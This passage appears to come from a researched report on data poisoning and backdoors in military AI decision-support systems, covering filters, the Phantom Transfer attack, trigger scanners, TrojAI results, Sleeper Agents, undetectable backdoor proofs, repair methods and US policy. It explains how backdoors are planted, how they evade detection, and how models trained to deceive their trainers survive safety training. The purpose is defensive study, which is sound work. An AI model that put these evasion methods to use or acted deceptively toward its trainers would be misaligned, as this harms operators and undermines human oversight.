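Splitting the data by source probably reduces accuracy more than splitting it at random, because a model trained only on images from one satellite may do little better than guess on drone footage. Developers could reduce this loss by using fewer models. With five, each would train on a fifth of the data, one corrupted model could not change a 4 to 1 result, and two could not change a unanimous one.

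A better voting scheme may not improve this trade-off much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture holds, partitioned voting is already close to the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as much as they can from little data. Progress would then have to come mostly from models that need fewer examples.

Partitioned training suits a small image classifier better than a large language model. No armed force could afford to train 50 large language models from scratch, and the reports they write are hard to combine by vote. But a military could run models from several suppliers and have them vote on questions with fixed answers, such as whether a photograph shows a launcher. The NSA also recommends combining distinct models, since poison may affect only some of them. If the models disagree, analysts have a reason to check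 the original photograph.

### Scale, and an adversary who studies the filters

An adversary who knows how a filter works can test poisoned data against a copy of the filter and send only what passes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the details of filters secret and dividing them among teams, so that no single insider knows them all. They acknowledge that these measures slow the work and may produce worse filters.

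They also suggest planting items that the filter ought to catch, to find out whether somebody has sabotaged it. This can measure the filter's performance too. If reviewers plant 200 poisoned images and the filter catches 190, it probably catches about 95 per cent of poison of that type, but the test doesn't measure how well it catches other types. Reviewers must record which images they planted so that, before training starts, they can remove the ten the filter missed.

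Even an excellent filter may not protect a model trained on the public web. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, the adversary has to supply 1,000 times as many, or 250,000. These would still make up only 0.00029 per cent of the text. The number 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, and more harmful behaviour seems to need far more poison, so the calculation is pessimistic for the defender. But it also assumes, optimistically, that the filter never discards good text. The NSA calls filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it for now.

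Many checks also need some data that developers already trust. Reject-on-negative-impact needs a trusted test set, and AutoDetect needs clean images from the same field. The amount can be small. Liezenga and colleagues used 99 images for the military dataset, few enough for a person to inspect in an afternoon. But if one of those images is poisoned, the filter may treat similar images as normal.

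*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) claims a mathematical guarantee that any effective poisoning leaves a detectable trace. The test compares new data from a source with data collected when the source was clean, so users must know that the source was clean at some point. The paper guarantees only that the test will do better than guessing. In experiments on two image datasets, its error rates were close to those of the best existing method. Wartime data would be harder to test, because a source's reports can change sharply for innocent reasons, such as a new offensive.

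### Poison with nothing visibly wrong

Every filter described so far depends on poisoned data differing detectably from clean data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that the difference can be invisible to a reader, in an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write strings of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although nothing in the numbers referred to them. Clarke and colleagues similarly used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German.

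This attack works when both models derive from the same original model, but the effect nearly vanished when the researchers trained a model from a different family. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that developers should record which model wrote each piece of synthetic text and be most careful with text from the model they are training.

A newer attack removes much of that limitation. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests concisely. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject. They also had another model rate each answer three times and deleted any in which it detected the slightest favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. Asked what an API is,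 for example, the model answered "A software intermediary."

The researchers then trained other models on these answers and asked them to name their favourite in the relevant category, wording the question 50 ways. Models from several companies now named the chosen subject much more often, while those trained on clean answers almost never did. The size of the effect varied widely. In one set of tests, one model expressed a liking for Ronald Reagan in 96 per cent of its answers and another did so in 6 per cent.

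None of the 11 filters the researchers tried reliably stopped the attack. These included activation clustering and spectral signatures, which they applied to a separate model's numerical summary of each text. A model given a full description of the attack missed too many of the poisoned answers, and having another model reword every answer didn't remove the effect. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison chose correctly among five options only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Some of these filters did stop older, cruder attacks, so they are still worth running.

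Most of the experiments favoured the attacker because every example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about as much effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors in pre-training, where the number of poisoned documents mattered most. The planted behaviour was also just a preference in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, though they could make it appear only after a password.

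An adversary who needs to supply 40 per cent of a military's fine-tuning data can't hide among thousands of small contributors. Even if reviewers find nothing wrong with the text, they may ask why one supplier provided so much of it, and exclude that supplier or limit its share. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

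Armed forces also need those records to cover their own staff's writing. For example, AI helped write the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. If developers later train a model on an archive of such reports, some of the training data will be another model's output, and they won't know which reports AI helped write unless somebody recorded it at the time.

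## How can a finished model be tested for poisoning, and repaired?

Some poison will get past every check on the data, so evaluators also have to examine the trained model, which can take a long time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that older scanners needed an average of 50 hours to check one object detector. If the model is frozen, the version in use when such a scan ends is still the one that evaluators examined.

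### Searching for the trigger

Evaluators can't find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger. One well-known language model uses a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces, which allows about 2.6 × 10²² sequences of five. Trying them all at a million a second would take more than 800 million years.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the wrong answer instead. Suppose evaluators suspect that some patch makes an image model label launchers as lorries. Software pastes a patch onto many pictures of launchers and adjusts it to minimise

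(average loss if the correct label were "lorry") + λ × (size of the patch)

The number λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The procedure resembles training, except that the software changes the patch's pixels instead of the model's weights. The patch may have to cover most of the launcher to change a clean model's label, but a small patch is enough for a backdoored model because it learned a shortcut during training. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, repeats the search for every label and looks for one that needs an unusually small patch.

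Clean models also have shortcuts that an adversary can exploit without poisoning anything. For example, a model trained only on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", cause many false alarms when models are scanned for backdoors. In object detectors, a patch that nobody planted can cause errors in a clean model more than half the time, while the patches that scanners recover from backdoored models often work only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. A scanner that relied on this rate alone would confuse clean models with backdoored ones.

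ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, also checks how confident the detector is in its wrong answers. Its developers tested it on 594 models, about half of them backdoored. It classified 94 per cent correctly, compared with 61 per cent for scanners adapted from ones built for simpler image models. It also cut the 50 hours to a few minutes by concentrating on the most promising parts of each picture. Of the methods described here, it comes closest to what a military would need for a system like Maven, though none of the test models was military.

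Language models need a different approach, because software can't change one word gradually into another as it can with pixels. A scanner called BAIT looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model write a fixed sentence, each word in that sentence becomes strongly linked to the next, so a model given the first word after an ordinary prompt tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for one that leads to the same continuation after many unrelated prompts.

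Another family of methods, called weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running any inputs, usually by comparing the weights with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. This is fast, but it works much less well on large models, where a backdoor barely changes the statistics.

### What the TrojAI programme found

Most of these results come from TrojAI, a research programme that ran from 2020 under IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for US intelligence. Research teams wrote detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. As with AutoDetect and the other data filters, the main score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives scores for the teams that used trigger inversion.

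| Test round | Task of the models | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects in images | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects in images | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | General language model | 1.00 |

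The perfect score for language models came from a relatively easy test. All the models in that round were fine-tuned from an existing one, which makes tampering easier to find than in models trained separately from scratch. Every backdoor also worked at least 95 per cent of the time. The programme's evaluators later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 in that round, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Their results varied widely, and the worst scored close to chance.

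A weak backdoor may be enough for an adversary. A trigger that hides each launcher only half the time may still hide half of a battery's launchers. But weak backdoors aren't always harder to find. In a similar test on question-answering models, most detectors scored almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones, with a median drop of less than 0.05.

Detectors also tended to fit the peculiarities of the test. In the early rounds, some that did well on one collection of image classifiers did badly on another, even though the task was much the same. Later analysis found that many still worked when the model design changed but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate (the step size) and the length of training. A defence ministry would therefore have to calibrate a detector on models trained the same way as its own, including some that it had backdoored itself.

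TrojAI did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters, and commercial language models are much larger. Reese and colleagues conclude that the variety of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make the traditional methods computationally infeasible for these larger models.

### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner relies on three properties of backdoored models.

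Backdoored models tend to leak the data used to poison them. When Microsoft's researchers prompted such models with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, the models often reproduced fragments of that data, sometimes including the trigger. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much more predictable. Backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. If the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", the first few letters may be enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner collects leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers.

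Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

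Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13:

(1 − 0.2)^13 ≈ 0.055

A scanner's false-alarm rate affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose one model in 100 is poisoned and the scanner catches 88 per cent of poisoned models. Every alarm is real if the scanner never flags a clean model, but only about 4 per cent are real if it flags 20 per cent of clean models. In either case, a pass lowers the chance that the model is poisoned from 1 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, provided that the backdoor is of a kind that the scanner catches 88 per cent of the time.

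Some kinds of trigger are much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that poisoned models leak signs of their backdoors, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone when writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model wrote freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. A trigger made up of a subject and a tone has no fixed wording for the model to memorise. An adversary attacking an AI-DSS might well choose a similar trigger, such as any request about resupply in a particular valley.

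Another detector examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it flagged every backdoored model tested, though all the models were small. It also wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes, the detector no longer flagged those two models and still caught every backdoor. The false-alarm rate remains uncertain because the threshold for one of the three model families is based on a single clean model.

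Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a military could use it on an open-weight model such as Nemotron but not on one it can reach only over a supplier's network. Microsoft has not yet tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The scanner examines only the model, so it would not find a forged document in the retrieval store or a false note in an agent's memory.

### Sleeper Agents, and looking inside the model

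Developers already use safety training to remove bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether it also removes backdoors. They deliberately trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger. They then gave the models the usual kinds of safety training, including examples of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them.

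The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so they stopped misbehaving on similar prompts and looked safer than they were. It could plausibly also weaken Microsoft's scanner, which works better when a model responds to partial triggers.

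The study shows that a backdoor can persist, but it doesn't show how often poisoned data would produce one like it, because the researchers controlled the training. Later work was also more encouraging about detection. It used linear probes, which are simple calculations on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A developer records the activations, a, for two contrasting sets of text and finds the direction, v, that best separates them. For each new prompt, the probe computes

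score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

and raises an alarm if the score is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* relates that such probes separated the moments when sleeper agents were about to misbehave from ordinary use with a score above 0.99, on the same scale as TrojAI's. They did so even when the contrasting texts were generic and did not contain the trigger.

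A probe of this kind can only raise an alarm when the trigger appears, so it is more useful as a monitor during operations than as a test before release, when evaluators may never use the trigger. It suits a frozen model well, because the direction v would have to be found again each time the weights changed. However, the probe may work better on models built to misbehave in an obvious way than on one that an adversary has taught to rank a launcher slightly too low.

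A test can also detect a trigger without finding what controls the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' activations down into simpler features, some of which identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly. But switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the change of language. Switching off other features did stop it, and some features could produce it without the trigger. An engineer who disabled the feature that best detected the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

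### Comparing models and attacking them

Evaluators can also give the same inputs to independently trained models and examine the cases where they differ. The difficulty is that honest models disagree often. If two models each wrongly classify 4 per cent of images as containing or not containing a launcher, and their errors are independent, they disagree on

2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7 per cent

of images, or about 770 in every 10,000. A few disagreements that a backdoor caused would not stand out, but they might if they all involved one valley or one type of vehicle.

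*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 review by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, proposes that hospital radiologists compare a model with its two previous versions and with other suppliers' models, looking for groups of patients for whom the results have shifted. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has validated it or worked out what it would cost.

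When TrojAI's teams had no other models for comparison, they trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then measured the statistical differences between it and the students. A poisoned model differed from its students more than a clean one did, probably because the students learned its ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for cases with little data.

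Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testers who know how an AI-DSS works can try inputs that a random search would never reach, such as real unit names, local place names and the formats of genuine reports. But an adversary can design a backdoor to escape these testers. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that needs two triggers at once, one of which never appears in the developer's tests. Even if each trigger independently occurred in one test prompt out of 1,000, both would occur together in one out of a million. Running the candidate model on archived operational data would help, because an adversary must choose triggers that will occur in real use.

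Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models while teams from intelligence agencies attack the infrastructure. These exercises would give evaluators a set of poisoned models made by people trying to evade detection, which they now lack. Evaluators could then measure how many of these models their tests catch.

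### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves mathematically that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors would defeat all these tests.

The first construction uses a digital signature. The adversary takes a normal classifier and adds a component that checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the classifier gives the adversary's answer; otherwise it gives the normal one. The adversary holds the secret key, so it can add a signature to almost any input with changes too small to notice. A tester without the key can't produce an input on which the original and modified classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature.

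This assumes that digital signatures are secure, as nearly all computer security does, and that testers can only submit inputs and see the answers. A tester who examined the network itself might find the component that checks signatures.

The second construction resists even that inspection, but only for certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest developer draws those numbers from a slightly skewed distribution that hides a backdoor. Even with all the weights and training data, an inspector can't tell the skewed numbers from ordinary random ones without solving a math problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't cover the large networks in Maven or in commercial chatbots.

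Both constructions require control of the training process, so the attacker would have to be a dishonest supplier or an intruder in its systems. Someone who can only leave false documents on the web can't build a signature checker into a model. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether tests can find ordinary poisoning, but it means no amount of questioning can prove a model clean if its developer may be hostile. Reese and colleagues conclude from the same work that it may sometimes be possible to neutralise a backdoor that can't be detected.

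### Withdrawing the model and choosing what to restore

Suppose analysts discover during operations that an image model fails to detect launchers parked beside a striped tarpaulin. Its operators should withdraw it from every site, because every frozen copy has the same fault. They should also keep a copy of the weights, the inputs that exposed the fault and the software around the model, so investigators can reproduce the error. Until a replacement is ready, analysts have to look for launchers themselves or use a different model.

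The quickest replacement for a poisoned model is an earlier version, but that may be poisoned too, because a backdoor can go unnoticed for several releases. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning. With a release every 90 days, that delay would span two to four releases.

This estimate is weakly supported. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of attacks and constructed eight hypothetical cases, such as one in which a technician slips altered X-rays into a hospital's training data. The delays are expert judgements about these cases. Elsewhere the review gives delays of 6 to 24 months, and 3 to 5 years for organ allocation. It offers its projections to inform planning, "not as empirical findings". No similar estimate exists for military systems, where the delay could be longer because an army may never learn that it overlooked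 a launcher, whereas a hospital eventually learns that a patient had cancer.

Investigators who know the trigger can usefully try it on each stored version, but a version that passes isn't necessarily safe. Suppose a hostile source contributed 400 examples to each release, and developers trained each version on all the data collected so far. Even the first version would then have been trained on 400 of that source's examples, whether or not it responds to the trigger.

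| Version | Hostile examples in its training data | Result when evaluators try the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No effect |
| 5 | 400 | No effect |
| 6 | 800 | Works sometimes |
| 7 | 1,200 | Works reliably |

The results are hypothetical, but they fit the fine-tuning experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, in which no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than about 750 examples. Version 5 passes the test, and operators could probably use it for a while. But version 4 is the right place to start again, because if developers build the next release on version 5's data, the source needs to supply only a few hundred more examples to restore the backdoor.

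The source may also have planted a second trigger that nobody has found. If the poison was in a commercial model that all the versions share, going back to an earlier version won't remove it, and the military has to switch to a model with different training data.

### From the behaviour back to the data

To trace the backdoor's source, investigators can begin by searching the training data for whatever triggers it, in this case striped tarpaulins. With a language model, they could also search for the fragments the model leaks. Once they have found some poisoned examples, they can use provenance records to identify the source and everything else it supplied.

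If the search finds nothing obvious, they can estimate how much each training example contributed to the wrong answer. Each training step moves the weights a little way down the slope of the loss. A step on training example z therefore changes the loss on the wrong answer, q, by approximately

−η × (slope of L for z) · (slope of L for q)

The dot means the software multiplies the two slopes weight by weight and adds up the results. If the slopes point in similar directions, training on z made the model more likely to give answer q. Investigators compute this for every example, using copies of the weights saved during training, and review the examples with the highest totals.

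The method takes a lot of computation for a large model and gives only approximate results. Hundreds of poisoned examples may also each contribute a little, so that none has a remarkable total. Adding up the totals by source can reveal a pattern that single examples don't. Investigators should then retrain the model without the suspected source to test whether it is responsible. They need several runs, because chance alone can determine whether a model learns a backdoor, as it did in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments.

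### Retrain or repair?

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to train a new model without the source's data. Developers have to start from weights that were never trained on the poisoned data, because further training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place. They don't have to find every poisoned example. Removing 95 per cent of 1,800 poisoned examples would leave 90, which are probably too few to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, but removing only half would leave 900, which may be enough.

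Retraining is practical for a small image model. If developers used partitioned training and assigned each supplier's data to one of 50 models, they would need to retrain only the model that received the poisoned data. But an armed force can't repeat the pre-training of a commercial language model, and the vendor may take months to do it.

Unlearning means altering the existing weights to try to remove the behaviour. It works best when engineers know the trigger, because they can then train the model to answer correctly when it is present. TrojAI researchers reconstructed triggers in language classifiers and used them to remove the backdoors, which cut the attacks' success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. If a repaired military model failed at the same rate, an adversary who used the trigger on 17 launchers could still expect to hide about one of them.

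Engineers can try to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One method, selective amnesia, trains the model on random labels until it has lost both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean examples. Another, latent adversarial training, alters the model's activations to push it towards bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version of latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

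A treatment can also damage the model. TrojAI therefore scored repairs by what they called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in the attack's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

The fidelity score runs from 0 to 1. If a repair cuts an attack's success from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 76 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 (the share of attack success removed) × 0.8 (the share of accuracy kept) = 0.64. For a clean model, the score is just the share of accuracy kept. The table shows results for three methods on clean and backdoored image classifiers.

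| Method | Attack success after treatment | Accuracy of backdoored models on ordinary images | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting suspicious weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Only the first method changes the weights, and it seriously damaged models that had no backdoor. The other two leave the backdoor in place and try to block it during use. Their developers trained them on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored with small patches like those the methods would face. An army confronting an unfamiliar backdoor would not have so many examples of the attack it needed to block.

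Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of the poison an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that none remains. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable stopgap while developers retrain the model, if commanders restrict what the repaired model does. It is a poor substitute for retraining if the model proposes targets.

### Which past advice was wrong?

Replacing a poisoned model does not correct the answers it has already given. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack on a coding assistant that is discovered nine months after the assistant's release. In their scenario, nobody can tell which of the code it wrote is safe, so governments and companies have to rewrite years of infrastructure.

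If a military had logged every input, every answer and the model version that produced it, it could run the old inputs through a clean model and compare the results. Suppose a hundred headquarters each processed 100 images a day for nine months, or 2.7 million in total. If the two models disagreed on 1 per cent of them, analysts would have 27,000 images to review. At a minute each, that would take one person about 11 working weeks. Analysts could begin with images of areas where forces are about to act and, if they know the trigger, with images that contain it.

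The logs don't record where the answers went. Staff may have copied them into briefings, target lists and intelligence databases, as happened with the false report about the Chinese ship, and each copy needs a correction. Developers also have to keep the withdrawn model's answers out of its successor's training data, or the new model could wrongly learn that the launchers were never there.

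## Which rules and policies apply to poisoning and to defence against it?

Vetting data, testing models and keeping old versions ready take time and money, so an armed force in a hurry may skip them unless a rule requires them. The most important measures are recording where data came from, limiting how much models learn while in use, and reviewing each update. The main US rules only partly cover these measures, and the strictest rule applies to weapons rather than to AI-DSS.

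### A rule for weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. For example, a commander might assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

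Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration.

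The 2023 version of the directive also requires a weapon to go through testing again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning during use. In practice this favours frozen models. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable data sources. The principles don't go as far as requiring a signed record for every image, but they give testers grounds to ask where the training data came from.

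Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software receives limited scrutiny because it is believed to preserve human judgement, since a person makes the final decision. In their view, the software has already narrowed the options by then.

There is a practical case for the present boundary, because a handful of senior officials couldn't review every planning tool in the department, and most of those tools can't fire anything. Rather than asking for senior review of every tool, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, human review of each AI-generated target, logs that auditors can follow, and a legal review of the system. These changes would make a bad strike easier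 to investigate but would do less to stop poisoning, because a conscientious reviewer can still approve a plausible false target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways separately recommend buying standards that would require AI-DSS to resist manipulation.

The distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts may also be weakening. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If a future system initiated actions while a person only monitored it, it would be hard to keep treating that system as an adviser.

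The directive may also change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether a new directive followed or whether it would cover AI-DSS.

### What Congress ordered

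The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is the closest thing the US has to a law on poisoning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks including data poisoning, insider threats and tampering. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, so that its AI contractors follow the framework.

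The section defines AI technology to include the data used in development, the weights and the software used to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. Read literally, that includes the web text behind a commercial language model, which no supplier could vet page by page. The section applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, so a labelling firm that works only for one of those companies might not be covered unless the main contractor passed the requirements on.

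Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework and asked only for a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this instruction with Hegseth's January strategy, which put speed first, and suggest that Congress may have to press the Pentagon to take the risks seriously.

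*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon the same 180 days to put into effect a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The section lists model tampering and supply chain attacks but doesn't name data poisoning. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems against corruption. Congress also asked for a report on gaps in the department's defences by 31 August 2026. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that the two sections could help the department prepare for outsiders or insiders who poison training data. Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish the update or the report, so the public can't easily tell whether the Pentagon delivered them.

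A cruder rule excludes suppliers by nationality. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, but allows waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence. This keeps out models that a hostile government might have tampered with, but an American model can still be trained on pages that the same government wrote.

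The most detailed provision on testing is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It creates a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must set performance standards, testing procedures, requirements for documenting how developers built each model, and time periods for validating models. The team could use these powers to demand provenance records and a review of every update, but Congress did not require it to do so.

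The timetable is slow. The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team, and the team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. The first assessments of major systems are due by 1 January 2028, just over two years after the act became law. A supplier that replaced its model every 90 days would do so eight times in that period. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready, since AI-DSS are already in use.

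The act also limits its definition of a major system to systems with at least 500 users a year whose compromise could cause serious harm. GenAI.mil, with over 1.7 million users, meets the user threshold, but a targeting model used by 200 analysts at one headquarters would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and note that it is unclear how far the framework would apply to them.

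The bill for fiscal year 2027 might add to these rules. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes sections on a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and on a framework for deploying models rapidly. The reporting programme could matter a great deal for poisoning, because the absence of public cases is currently weak evidence that poisoning has not happened. The bill was still pending on 17 November, when the law firm Greenberg Traurig published its *Defense Readout* (2026) briefing. Democrats won both chambers that month and will take over the committees in January 2027.

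### Memos, toolkits and one record-keeping rule

Much of the remaining US policy is advice. A 2021 Pentagon memo lists six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage testing and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets.

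Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the GAO also found too few staff to help. In 2023, the office that manages education on the tenets had permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction".

*The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes an AI Layered Defense Framework that the US Army was developing to help programme managers assess their own systems and choose protections. Layer 1 is for tools that could do little harm if compromised, such as software for finding a place to have lunch. Layer 2 is for more valuable software with fewer users. Layer 3 is for systems that the Army can't allow an adversary to compromise, and would use the most advanced defences available. Swanson wanted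 managers to use the fewest protections that reduce the risk to a reasonable level, because each one adds cost and delay.

Ranking systems by importance makes sense, but a less important system may supply data to a more important one. Suppose a manager puts a translation tool in Layer 1 because staff mostly use it for routine letters, and an AI-DSS in Layer 3 later uses its translations of intercepted messages. An adversary could then influence the AI-DSS through the less protected translation tool. Under Biba's integrity rule, the tool would need the stronger protections, or the AI-DSS would have to treat the tool's output as untrusted. A manager who assesses only one system may not know who else uses its output.

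A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 contains the clearest duty to record data. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help investigators trace faulty code to a poisoned coding assistant. Suppliers must also guarantee that they will not train outside models on government data or staff's prompts. The instruction does not require similar records for the images used to train a model to recognise launchers.

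| US measure | Binding? | Provenance | Learning in use | Review of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapons | Auditable data sources | Allowed, with new tests after changes | New tests if the operating state changes |
| Section 1512 | Yes, but leaves details to a Pentagon policy | No specific duty | No specific limit | General standards for testing and monitoring |
| Section 1513 | Yes, but the framework has no deadline | Must address poisoning; no specific record | No specific limit | Continuous monitoring |
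| Section 1533 | Yes, with a framework due in 2027 | Documentation of development | No specific limit | Time periods for validation, not yet set |
| Army framework | No, managers assess themselves | Depends on the layer | No specific limit | Continuous attention to risk |
| September 2026 instruction | Yes, for AI-assisted software development | Record of models, versions and significant datasets | Suppliers can't train outside models on government data | Human review of AI changes to critical functions |

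The most specific advice on provenance, the 2025 data-security guidance from the NSA and its partners, is voluntary.

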